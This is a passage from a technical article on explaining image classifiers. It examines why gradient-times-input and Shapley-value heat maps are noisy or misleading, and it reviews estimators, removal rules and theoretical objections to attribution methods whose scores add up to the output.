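| Map for "3" after competition | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Pixel B supports "3", but it supports "5" more, although the logit for "5" is much lower. Gupta and Arora take this as a sign that B may be irrelevant to "3". The remaining scores add up to 5 rather than 6, so competition relies on the summation property but produces scores that no longer satisfy it. Competition also keeps or removes a pixel's entire score, so a pixel with scores of 4.01 for one label and 4 for another would keep all 4.01, although it barely distinguishes between them.

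With random gradients, each of $k$ labels is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score. Gupta and Arora conclude that competition erases the pixel with probability $1 - 1/k$, or 90% for ten labels. That figure omits their rule for the lowest negative scores, which keeps about as many additional pixels. The full rule would erase roughly 80% of pixels with ten labels and 99.8% with ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

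The experiments are consistent with this reasoning. On VGG-19, the competitive map went almost blank when Gupta and Arora randomised any single layer, while the ordinary gradient-times-input map still showed a bird. On a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, competition removed the outline of the digit. But the number of labels alone would make a map nearly blank, so these results don't show that the pixels that survive in a trained network are the right ones. For trained networks, Gupta and Arora compared the maps by eye and judged the competitive maps similar in quality to gradient-times-input maps.

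They also try to explain why competition doesn't blank out a trained network's map too. By the summation property, the dot product of the gradient and the input equals the logit. In a well-trained network, the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so its gradient lines up with the input more closely than theirs do. After scaling the gradient and the input to length 1, they typically found a dot product of 0.1 to 0.2. Two unrelated random vectors with 10,000 coordinates would give about 0.01.

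They then model the input as a random vector with this extra alignment to the chosen label's gradient. A second label's gradient resembles the chosen label's on half of the coordinates, which represent features the labels share, and is unrelated to it on the other half. The two halves contribute equally to the chosen label's logit. The second label gets about half as much from the shared half as the chosen label does, so it loses to the chosen label on many of those coordinates. In simulations, a constant fraction of the chosen label's score survived in both halves.

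Gupta and Arora call the model "simplistic but illustrative". Real gradients are not random vectors, and the model has only one competing label, while ImageNet has 999. They add that scores are concentrated on few pixels. If each label puts most of its score on 20% of the pixels, they estimate that two labels compete on only 4%. This estimate assumes that the important pixels for each label are independent, but the method exists because different labels' maps overlap. Even with independence, a pixel that matters to the chosen label in a ten-label task would have no competition from the other nine with probability $0.8^9$, or about 13%. With 999 other labels, it would almost always have competition. Most surviving pixels must therefore score higher for the chosen label than for competing labels, and only the alignment between gradient and input favors the chosen label in that comparison.

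## Why Shapley-value maps of images are noisy

Shapley-value maps of photographs can look noisy, even though Shapley values don't use derivatives and so jumps in the gradient cannot be the cause. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that a standard estimator produced noisy maps that failed to pick out the important regions. Some of this noise is sampling error, which shrinks as the estimator runs the network on more subsets of the pixels. Some noise would remain even in exact Shapley values, because of how these values divide credit and which incomplete images they average over.

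### Sampling error

The simplest estimator follows the definition, but averages the effect of adding pixel $i$ over $m$ random orders instead of all of them:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[ v(S_j \cup \{i\}) - v(S_j) \big]$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of pixels that came before $i$ in the $j$-th order. The orders are independent, so the estimate has the standard error of any mean of $m$ independent draws:

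$$\text{SE}(\hat{\phi}_i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the pixel's effect across orders.

This error falls slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 players if each pixel, with its three colour values, counts as one. If the players share 10 logits, the average score is about 0.0002. If a typical pixel's effect has a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error after 100 orders is 0.002, or ten times the average score. Those 100 orders take about 5 million runs of the network. Reducing the standard error to the size of the average score takes about 10,000 orders, or 500 million runs. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports timings for one network that work out at roughly 170 runs per second. At that speed, the map for a single photograph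 would take about five weeks.

A standard deviation of 0.02 is not extreme. If the pixels' effects in a given order were unrelated except that they must add up to 10, the logit would typically be about 2 above or below a steady climb when half the pixels are present.

Sampling error of this size looks like grain because the errors in neighbouring pixels don't tend to go in the same direction. Checking the summation property doesn't reveal the error, because a map computed from one order satisfies the property as well as a map computed from a million.

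### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, turns the estimation into a regression. It approximates the output for each set $S$ of pixels by a constant plus one coefficient for each pixel in the set, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} w(S) \Big( v(S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \Big)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

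The constant $\beta_0$ must equal the output with nothing present, and the coefficients must add up to the full output minus $\beta_0$. With these weights, the best coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the sum includes every subset.

For example, the two-input network $f$ from earlier outputs 0 with only $x_1$ present, 1 with only $x_2$, and 2 with both. Coefficients of 0 and 1 would fit the first two outputs perfectly, but the coefficients must add up to 2. Because the two single-input subsets have equal weight, the regression splits the remaining 1 equally between the coefficients, which gives the Shapley values, $(0.5, 1.5)$.

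For an image, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$ and fits the regression to them. Each run of the network then helps estimate every coefficient. Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but that nobody had proved they are right on average for a finite sample. The original method also provides no error bars and no guidance on how many subsets to draw.

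To investigate, Covert and Lee derived a version that is provably unbiased and whose variance falls as $1/m$ for $m$ subsets. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data. Nearly all of the error in both came from variance, which was much lower in the original, so they recommend the original even though it has not been proved unbiased. They also suggest pairing each sampled subset with its complement, which speeds up convergence, and give a way to estimate the remaining error.

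When each pixel is a separate feature, the regression has 50,176 coefficients and no unique solution unless the sample contains about that many subsets. The SHAP software can penalize the size of the coefficients to help select a solution. The usual penalty sets many coefficients to zero, so the map may look clean because of the penalty rather than the network.

### Credit shared among redundant pixels

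Taking more samples cannot remove a pattern that is present in the exact Shapley values. Suppose that $k$ pixels are interchangeable and that any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. In every order, the first of these pixels to be added gets credit for the full increase, and the others get none. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$. The cat's two ears in the saturation example, which scored 0.5 each, are the case $k = 2$.

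Textures can come close to this, since many small areas of fur provide much the same evidence. Suppose the "cat" logit rises by 1 if at least one of 1,000 fur pixels is present, and by 0.05 if a certain background pixel is present, whatever else is in the image. Each fur pixel then has a Shapley value of 0.001, and the background pixel has a value of 0.05. On a heat map scaled to the largest value, the background pixel is a bright dot and the fur is almost invisible, although removing all the fur would lower the logit 20 times as much as removing the background pixel.

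The map also doesn't show whether the evidence in the fur is redundant. If the output rose by 1 only when all 1,000 pixels were present, the last pixel added would get all the credit, and each pixel's average over all orderings would again be 0.001.

Redundancy also increases the sampling error relative to the score. A fur pixel's effect is 1 with probability $1/k$ and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. After $m$ orders, the standard error is about $\sqrt{k/m}$ times the score. With 1,000 fur pixels and 1,000 orders, the standard error is as large as the score. About 37% of the fur pixels would never come first and would score zero, while others would get 0.001, 0.002 or more. Even if the exact scores were the same across the region, the map would still show salt-and-pepper noise there after 50 million runs of the network.

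### Images with scattered pixels missing

Most of the Shapley average comes from images that don't look like photographs. Pixel $i$ is equally likely to appear anywhere in the order, so the number of pixels already present is equally likely to be any number from zero to all the others. Half of the average comes from images missing more than half their pixels, and only 1% comes from images that are at least 99% complete.

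The missing pixels are also scattered at random. When half of the pixels are missing, a 224-by-224 image contains, on average, less than one intact four-by-four square.

Training does not prepare an ordinary network for incomplete images. The CIFAR-10 network of Carter and colleagues, for example, did no better than chance when given a random 5% of the pixels. An isolated pixel on a plain background is a sharp dot, and filters in the early layers may respond to it whether or not it belongs to the object. An exact Shapley value includes these responses. It correctly describes the network's outputs on the incomplete images, but those outputs may have little to do with how the network classified the photograph.

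### Baseline, marginal and conditional removal

The outputs on incomplete images depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three rules:

- Baseline removal takes the missing values from one fixed reference image, such as a black one.
- Marginal removal takes them from a random image in the data, ignoring the pixels that remain, and averages the output over many such images.
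- Conditional removal averages the output over images that agree with the pixels that remain.

Sarpong and Commey also call the marginal rule "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word only for filling in values according to a causal model of the data.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how much the rule can matter, using a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. Almost all of the data consist of the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, in equal numbers. The input to explain, $(5, 5)$, is very rare. The table adds a baseline of $(1, 1)$ for comparison.

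| Removal rule | Output with neither | With only $x$ | With only $y$ | With both | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Under the conditional rule, learning that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is also 5, because no other example in the data has $x = 5$. The ignored input therefore gets half of the credit. The null-player axiom still holds for $v$, but it no longer guarantees that an input the model never uses gets a score of zero.

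The marginal score of $y$ is the average of its baseline scores, which are 24 for the baseline $(1, 1)$ and 21 for $(1, 2)$. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves this in general. Marginal removal therefore does not depend on a single reference colour, but it adds a second source of sampling error because the estimator has to draw replacement images as well as orders.

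Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional rules give the same result only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. Sundararajan and Najmi find it counterintuitive that the conditional rule can credit a feature the model doesn't use, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that this happens in a linear model when a feature's coefficient is zero. However, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

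In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional removal on practical grounds. They built a dataset in which the correct explanation is known. Each normal example has 20 features that are all close to 0 or all close to 1. In an outlier, the first five features take the opposite value from the rest. A detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation of its output as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had little noise, and two-thirds were wrong when they had the most. Conditional removal produced far fewer errors. Marginal removal fails here because it creates new outliers by combining values near 0 with values near 1.

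They then explained a network that classifies black-and-white MNIST digits. Conditional removal concentrated the credit on clearly visible strokes, while marginal removal gave weaker scores spread over the whole area of the digit. Both maps explained the same prediction and had the same total. Frye and colleagues compared the maps by eye on a few random digits, but they also measured how a pixel's average effect depends on how many other pixels are present. With marginal removal, almost all of the effect came from nearly complete images.

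That average is the amount by which the mean output rises when one more pixel is added. So for most of each order, the network's mean output on the spliced digits came no closer to its final prediction. Individual pixels could still gain or lose credit at those stages, as long as the gains and losses cancelled out, which would explain why the marginal maps have so much scatter.

Conditional removal may give cleaner maps partly because they describe how informative each feature is, rather than how the model uses it. Frye and colleagues show that if a model's probabilities are perfectly accurate, its conditional Shapley values depend only on how informative each feature is about the label. They consider this an advantage. When they retrained a network that predicts income so that it ignored a person's sex, it still made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex dropped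 to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar and still reflected the association. But conditional scores may mislead an auditor who wants to know what a skin-cancer classifier uses. If doctors always drew ink marks beside the ruler, the marks would get a share of the ruler's credit even if the network ignored them.

Conditional removal is also hard to compute for photographs. The simplest approach is to average over the training images that match the remaining pixels exactly. A pixel can have any of about 16.8 million colours, so a few pixels usually match no image except the one being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when each feature value on its own is unique to the explained image, all features get equal scores whatever the model computes, so the map would be uniform and uninformative.

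Frye and colleagues instead trained one network to generate plausible missing values, and another, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's output directly from an incomplete input. They measured the squared difference between each method's estimate from an incomplete input and the model's output on the complete input. On MNIST, this error was 0.0448 with marginal splicing, 0.0257 with the generator and 0.0121 with the surrogate. The error cannot reach zero, because an incomplete digit doesn't fully determine the model's output on the complete one.

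Estimating conditional values is still an active research problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with networks pretrained on tables, which usually have far fewer columns than a photograph has pixels.

### Patches

Grouping pixels reduces the number of players. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches, typically divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The players can be these patches or superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels.

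In the earlier illustration, 10 logits shared among 196 patches average about 0.05 each. If the logit deviates from a steady climb by as much as before, the standard deviation of a patch's effect is about 0.32. Reducing the standard error to the size of the average score then takes about 40 orders, or fewer than 8,000 runs instead of 500 million. Reducing it to a tenth of the average would take about 770,000 runs. Covert and colleagues needed between 300,000 and 1.2 million runs per image for KernelSHAP to converge on 196 patches, though with a different estimator and stopping rule.

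With patches, however, someone has to choose the map's resolution before seeing what the network depends on. If a prediction depends on fifty scattered pixels, a patch map cannot show them. It may look cleaner than a pixel map only because it is too coarse to show fine scatter.

A patch's score can also differ from the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose any one of three pixels is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, so each scores $1/3$. If two of them form a patch and the third stands alone, the patch and the third pixel are interchangeable, so each scores $1/2$. The patch's two pixels scored $2/3$ in total when they were separate, so moving the grid boundaries can move credit from one part of the image to another.

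Unfamiliar images are still a problem when patches are removed instead of pixels. Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images given to vision transformers and compared the predictions with those on the full images. With most removal methods, the predictions stayed close until about a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, they diverged unless the researchers had first trained the network further on incomplete images. Three-quarters of the Shapley average comes from images with more than a quarter of their patches missing.

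### Networks that predict Shapley values

FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, spreads the cost over many images by training an explainer, a network that takes an image and outputs a score for each superpixel and label. Training the explainer on correct Shapley values would be too expensive. It instead learns from KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over images $x$ and random sets $S$:

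$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S} \Big[ \Big( v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x; \theta) \Big)^2 \Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the explainer's weights. If the scores must add up to the right total, an explainer that minimises this error perfectly outputs the exact Shapley values. To compute $v_x(S)$, Jethani and colleagues use a surrogate like that of Frye and colleagues, which approximates conditional removal.

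They tested the method on a ResNet-50 classifier with a grid of 14 by 14 superpixels. Their exclusion and inclusion measures resemble the deletion and insertion scores, but record how often a separately trained evaluation network still agrees with the original network's top label. These are the results on Imagenette:

| Method | Exclusion (lower is better) | Inclusion (higher is better) | Minutes to explain 1,000 images | Minutes of training |
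|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,089.5 | none |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586.1 | 73.2 |
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 146.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.92 | none |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.05 | none |

Replacing the zero baseline with the surrogate improved KernelSHAP on both measures, which suggests that the removal rule caused part of the problem. FastSHAP did better still on exclusion but slightly worse on inclusion. On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP with the surrogate produced visibly noisy maps but had the best inclusion score of all the methods tested (0.86, against 0.78 for FastSHAP), so a noisy map can still rank pixels usefully.

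Including training, FastSHAP takes less time than KernelSHAP with the zero baseline after about 135 images. However, the experiment doesn't show how close FastSHAP's image scores are to the true Shapley values, which Jethani and colleagues considered infeasible to compute for images. They measured that error only on tabular data, where KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs to match FastSHAP on three datasets. In the image experiments, they also dropped the step that enforces the summation property, so the scores in those maps may not add up to the right total.

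Covert and colleagues did measure the error on images. Their ViT Shapley method trains an explainer for vision transformers in much the same way. They remove a patch by blocking the network's attention to it, and train the classifier further so that it predicts sensibly when patches are missing. For 100 Imagenette images, they ran KernelSHAP until it converged and used the result as the ground truth.

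The explainer's scores correlated with the converged values at nearly 0.8 for the image's own label and nearly 0.7 on average for the other labels. KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 runs to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The explainer takes about 10 milliseconds per image, after 19 hours of training for Imagenette or 60 hours for a collection of X-rays. KernelSHAP took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image to converge.

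The remaining error affects the deletion score, which was 0.589 for the converged values, 0.691 for the explainer and 0.951 for a random ranking. Covert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the explainer's average error, but it depends on the lowest loss that exact values could achieve, which nobody knows in advance. They acknowledge that this dependence and the looseness of the limit make it unappealing as a measure of accuracy.

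In their examples, the maps from long KernelSHAP runs and from the explainer look nearly identical, and the explainer's maps often highlight the main object. This is some evidence that much of the scatter in Shapley maps that use less computation comes from too few samples and unsuitable fill-ins, at least when the players are patches. This evidence does not extend to single pixels, where redundancy divides the credit much further.

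### Whether a learned predictor is intrinsic

Baseline and marginal Shapley values are intrinsic in Gupta and colleagues' sense because they depend only on the classifier's outputs and the chosen fill-in. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, as their designers tested them, rely on separately trained networks, so they are not intrinsic.

The explainer is the smaller departure, because it only approximates a quantity that someone could compute without it. But its errors are harder to notice than sampling error, because it gives the same answer every time. It has also learned from thousands of images where important regions tend to be, so its mistakes may look like plausible objects rather than noise. A user can check it by running a sampler on a few images, which takes about an hour per image.

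Such a check doesn't solve the problem that the surrogate changes what the scores measure. They describe how a second network responds to incomplete images, and the original classifier may respond differently. Covert and colleagues suggest training the classifier on randomly masked images from the start. Its own outputs can then define $v$, and only the explainer is an extra network. In their tests, the method also performed best on a classifier trained this way, but an auditor explaining a classifier that somebody else has already trained doesn't have this option.

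## Whether scores that add up to the output explain it

Even with exact derivatives and no sampling error, gradient-times-input and Shapley maps would face a more basic objection, that the summation property fixes the total of the scores but not which pixels receive them. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, it gives one equation for 150,528 unknown scores. Shuffling a map's scores among the pixels would leave the total unchanged.

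### Credit and sufficiency

High-scoring pixels need not be sufficient to produce the output, even when the scores add up to it, though people often read heat maps as showing which pixels are sufficient. A set of pixels is sufficient if the output stays about the same when a fill-in replaces all the others. In the two-input network $f$ from earlier, at $(2, 1)$, gradient-times-input gives the second input a score of 2 and the first a score of zero. But keeping only the second input yields an output of 1, and adding the first raises it to 2. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5 also differ from the outputs that the inputs yield alone, which are 0 and 1.

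The mismatch comes from the unit of output that the two inputs produce only together. The scores must add up to 2, so some input has to get credit for that unit. Shapley values are also the same whether any one of the 1,000 fur pixels is enough or all are needed, so a pixel's score doesn't show what it yields alone.

This matters when someone uses the scores to choose pixels. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use toy counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against feature selection, the task of choosing which inputs to keep. An invented example with three pixels shows one way this can happen. Pixels A and B are duplicates, and the output rises by 6 if at least one of them is present. Pixel C adds 2 regardless of the others. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the full output of 8. Keeping the two highest-scoring pixels,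 A and B, gives an output of 6, whereas keeping A and C gives 8. The symmetry axiom forces A and B to have the same score, but a good selection would keep only one of them.

### The same probabilities from different logits

The total itself is also less meaningful than it looks. Both methods usually divide up a logit, but only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this leaves the gradient of a single logit arbitrary. Let $g$ be any function of the image, and add it to the logit $f_j$ of every label $j$:

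$$\frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{f_i}}{e^g \sum_j e^{f_j}} = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

$$\nabla (f_i + g) = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

Shapley values of logits have the same problem. By the additivity axiom, the scores for $f_i + g$ are the scores for $f_i$ plus the scores for $g$. This holds for baseline, marginal and conditional removal because each rule computes $v$ by averaging the model's outputs, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If $g$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates, $\sum_k a_k x_k$, and the fill-in is zero, gradient-times-input and Shapley values both add $a_k x_k$ to the score of coordinate $k$. The weights can therefore be chosen to give each nonzero coordinate any score in either map.

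For example, let $f$ be the "cat" logit, let "dog" be the only other label, with a logit of 0, and add $g = x_1 - x_2$ to both. At $(2, 1)$ this gives:

| | Original network | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" logit | 2 | 3 |
| "Dog" logit | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient-times-input for "cat" | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Shapley values for "cat" | (0.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |

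Both methods rank $x_2$ first in the original network and $x_1$ first in the altered one. The scores add up to the "cat" logit in each case, so checking the sum cannot show which map, if either, explains the prediction.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect by altering a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. Heat maps computed from the altered network's logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class of the image, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

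One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, since $g$ then cancels. But the user has to choose the second label, and the map then explains why the network favours "cat" over "dog" rather than why it predicts "cat". Explaining the probability also removes $g$, but makes saturation worse. Gupta and Arora's competition between labels only partly avoids the problem, because adding the same amount to a pixel's score for every label doesn't change which label scores highest, but can change the score's sign and how much of it the method keeps.

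This also matters for networks that nobody has tampered with, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. They hypothesise that the exponential of a logit behaves like an unnormalised probability of seeing the image given the label. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of the class, rather than which changes distinguish the class from others.

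To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra penalty that brought this implicit distribution closer to the real one. They report that the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, while moving the distribution away from the real one had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20% with the penalty, so, as with adversarial training, the better map explains a different model from the original. They also recommend that tests which remove pixels record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits, as the insertion and deletion scores already do.

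### What the scores reveal about small changes

A positive score also doesn't mean that increasing an input would increase the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that rates people by computing $2 - (x - 1)^2$ from one input $x$, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. The average output is 0, so for someone with $x = 1$, whose output is 2, the Shapley value of $x$ is 2. The output peaks at $x = 1$, so any change to $x$ would lower it, even though that person might conclude from the positive score that a higher $x$ would improve the result.

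Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this to every method with two properties. The first is the summation property, measured against the average output on a baseline image or distribution. The second is linearity, which they define more narrowly than Shapley's additivity axiom. If a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score must be what it would be if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal removal have both properties. For a model $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the two properties together force the score of input $i$ to be

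$$f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

where $X_i$ comes from the baseline distribution. The score depends on the function's value at $x_i$ and its average over the baseline, but not on its slope near $x_i$. Four one-input models, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, illustrate the consequence:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
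| Rises to 1.5 at 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Falls to −0.5 at 0.5, then rises | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A feature can score 1 whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the actual input, and it can score 0 even when the output responds to every small change.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must sometimes fall outside the range of values that the question is about. A black pixel compared with a black baseline does not meet this condition. Second, for any behavior of the output within that range, the class of possible models must include models that behave the same way there and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

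Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as whether the output rises or falls. For each behaviour, take the rule's success rate on the model with that behaviour where the rule does worst. According to the theorem, the two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The result covers two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where the user asks whether to raise or lower an input to get a better outcome. The other is finding spurious features, for instance by asking whether changing a watermark on an X-ray affects the output at all.

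SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the requirements in the theorem, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

The limit applies to the worst case, so it doesn't prove that scores from trained networks are uninformative. But Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem extends beyond unusual models. They show that for the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input at a time, by up to 10% of its range, to find the true answers. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every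 test.

On the three image datasets, however, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to chance, even though their scores don't have to add up to the output. They outperformed the methods whose scores do add up only on some of the tabular datasets. The image experiments therefore show that single-pixel questions are hard for all of these methods, but they don't establish that summation is the cause.

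The theorem also doesn't show whether high-scoring pixels are sufficient, because testing sufficiency means replacing many pixels completely with a fill-in, and the theorem covers only changes too small to reach the baseline. The sufficiency objection depends on examples such as the duplicate pixels above, where the scores are exact but select the wrong pair.

### Gradient-times-input and the theorem

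The theorem doesn't cover gradient-times-input. The first property must hold for every model in the class, but gradient-times-input generally lacks it when a network has biases. If the class contains only ReLU networks without biases, the scores do add up relative to a zero baseline, but the class is no longer rich enough for the theorem. A one-input network of this kind satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for positive $t$, so its output can't bend between 0 and 1, but three of the four models in the table do.

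This gives the method a limited advantage. For a pixel with a nonzero value, dividing the score by the value recovers the derivative, which shows how the output responds to a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this guarantee for the plain gradient, but how small the change must be depends on the model. A ReLU network can have a border between linear regions arbitrarily close to the image, so no fixed size of change is safe for all networks. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient can fail on questions about moderately larger changes.

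A more reliable way to answer such questions is to run the network on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the user knows a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. To detect whether changes of up to $\delta$ in one input can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$, one tries $n$ random changes and looks for a response. The test never raises a false alarm when there is no response to find, and it detects a real one with probability

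$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of about 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can change together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for mapping the whole image.

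### Objections to the Shapley axioms

Kumar and colleagues also question whether the axioms describe importance. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Their example is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with a mean of zero. If the inputs are 10, 1 and 1, the output is 10. The expected output is zero whenever any input is missing, so each input has a Shapley value of 10/3, even though the first is ten times as large as the others.

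Equal scores are reasonable if the question is whether each input's presence matters, because the output needs all three inputs and removing any one reduces the output's expected value to zero. They don't show how the sizes of the inputs affected the result.

Another objection is that duplicating an input can change the scores of the others. Suppose the expected output is 6 when A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, so each scores 3. Now add an input C that always equals B. Under conditional removal, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so A's score rises to 4, while B and C get 1 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that the scores change even though the two versions of the model agree on all real data. The relative importance of A and B therefore depends on whether someone chooses to count C as a separate player. For photographs, where neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, choosing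 the resolution is part of that decision.

More generally, *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why an input's importance to a full model should depend on an average over every smaller set of inputs, and why importance should be additive when inputs interact.

### Replies and recent proposals

Defenders reply that a Shapley value isn't wrong for failing to show whether an input is sufficient, because it was designed to measure a different, defined quantity. Van Batenburg describes this quantity as an input's average contribution over sets of inputs.

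An example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows how far apart the two questions can be. A model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ guarantees it whatever $x_2$ is. If missing inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only $x_1$, 1.25 with only $x_2$, and 1 with both. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it guarantees the output. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 0.25, which is the whole difference between the output and the expected output with neither input known. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls this a cancelling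 effect, in which an input that influences the decision has a low score because its positive and negative contributions offset each other.

Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading because the scores disagree with relevance, which they define by sufficiency. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set whose values guarantee the prediction. The example therefore refutes the common reading of a zero score as "this input didn't matter", but not the claim that 0 is the correct average contribution. The defenders' reply is therefore valid for the formula but not for the way many people use the map.

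The critics have also moved closer to the defenders' position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that they go wrong by counting sets of features that should not count. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) accept that current SHAP scores have serious flaws but propose keeping Shapley values with a new definition. In the 2026 version, $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. This gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0 in the example above.

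Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with standard SHAP on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, measuring how well the two rankings agreed on their top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.0 on MNIST to 0.84 on a small decision tree. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the three datasets where the average was above 0.5. The comparison shows that the two definitions often favour different inputs, but not which is more useful.

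For complex models, their software checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of pixels counts as sufficient if every sampled image that matches it gets the same label, which is easy to satisfy when few images match. The new scores also have the problem of equal division, since two pixels score 0.5 each whether either one alone guarantees the prediction or both are needed. So even with sufficiency built into $v$, a viewer can't tell from the map which sets of pixels are sufficient.

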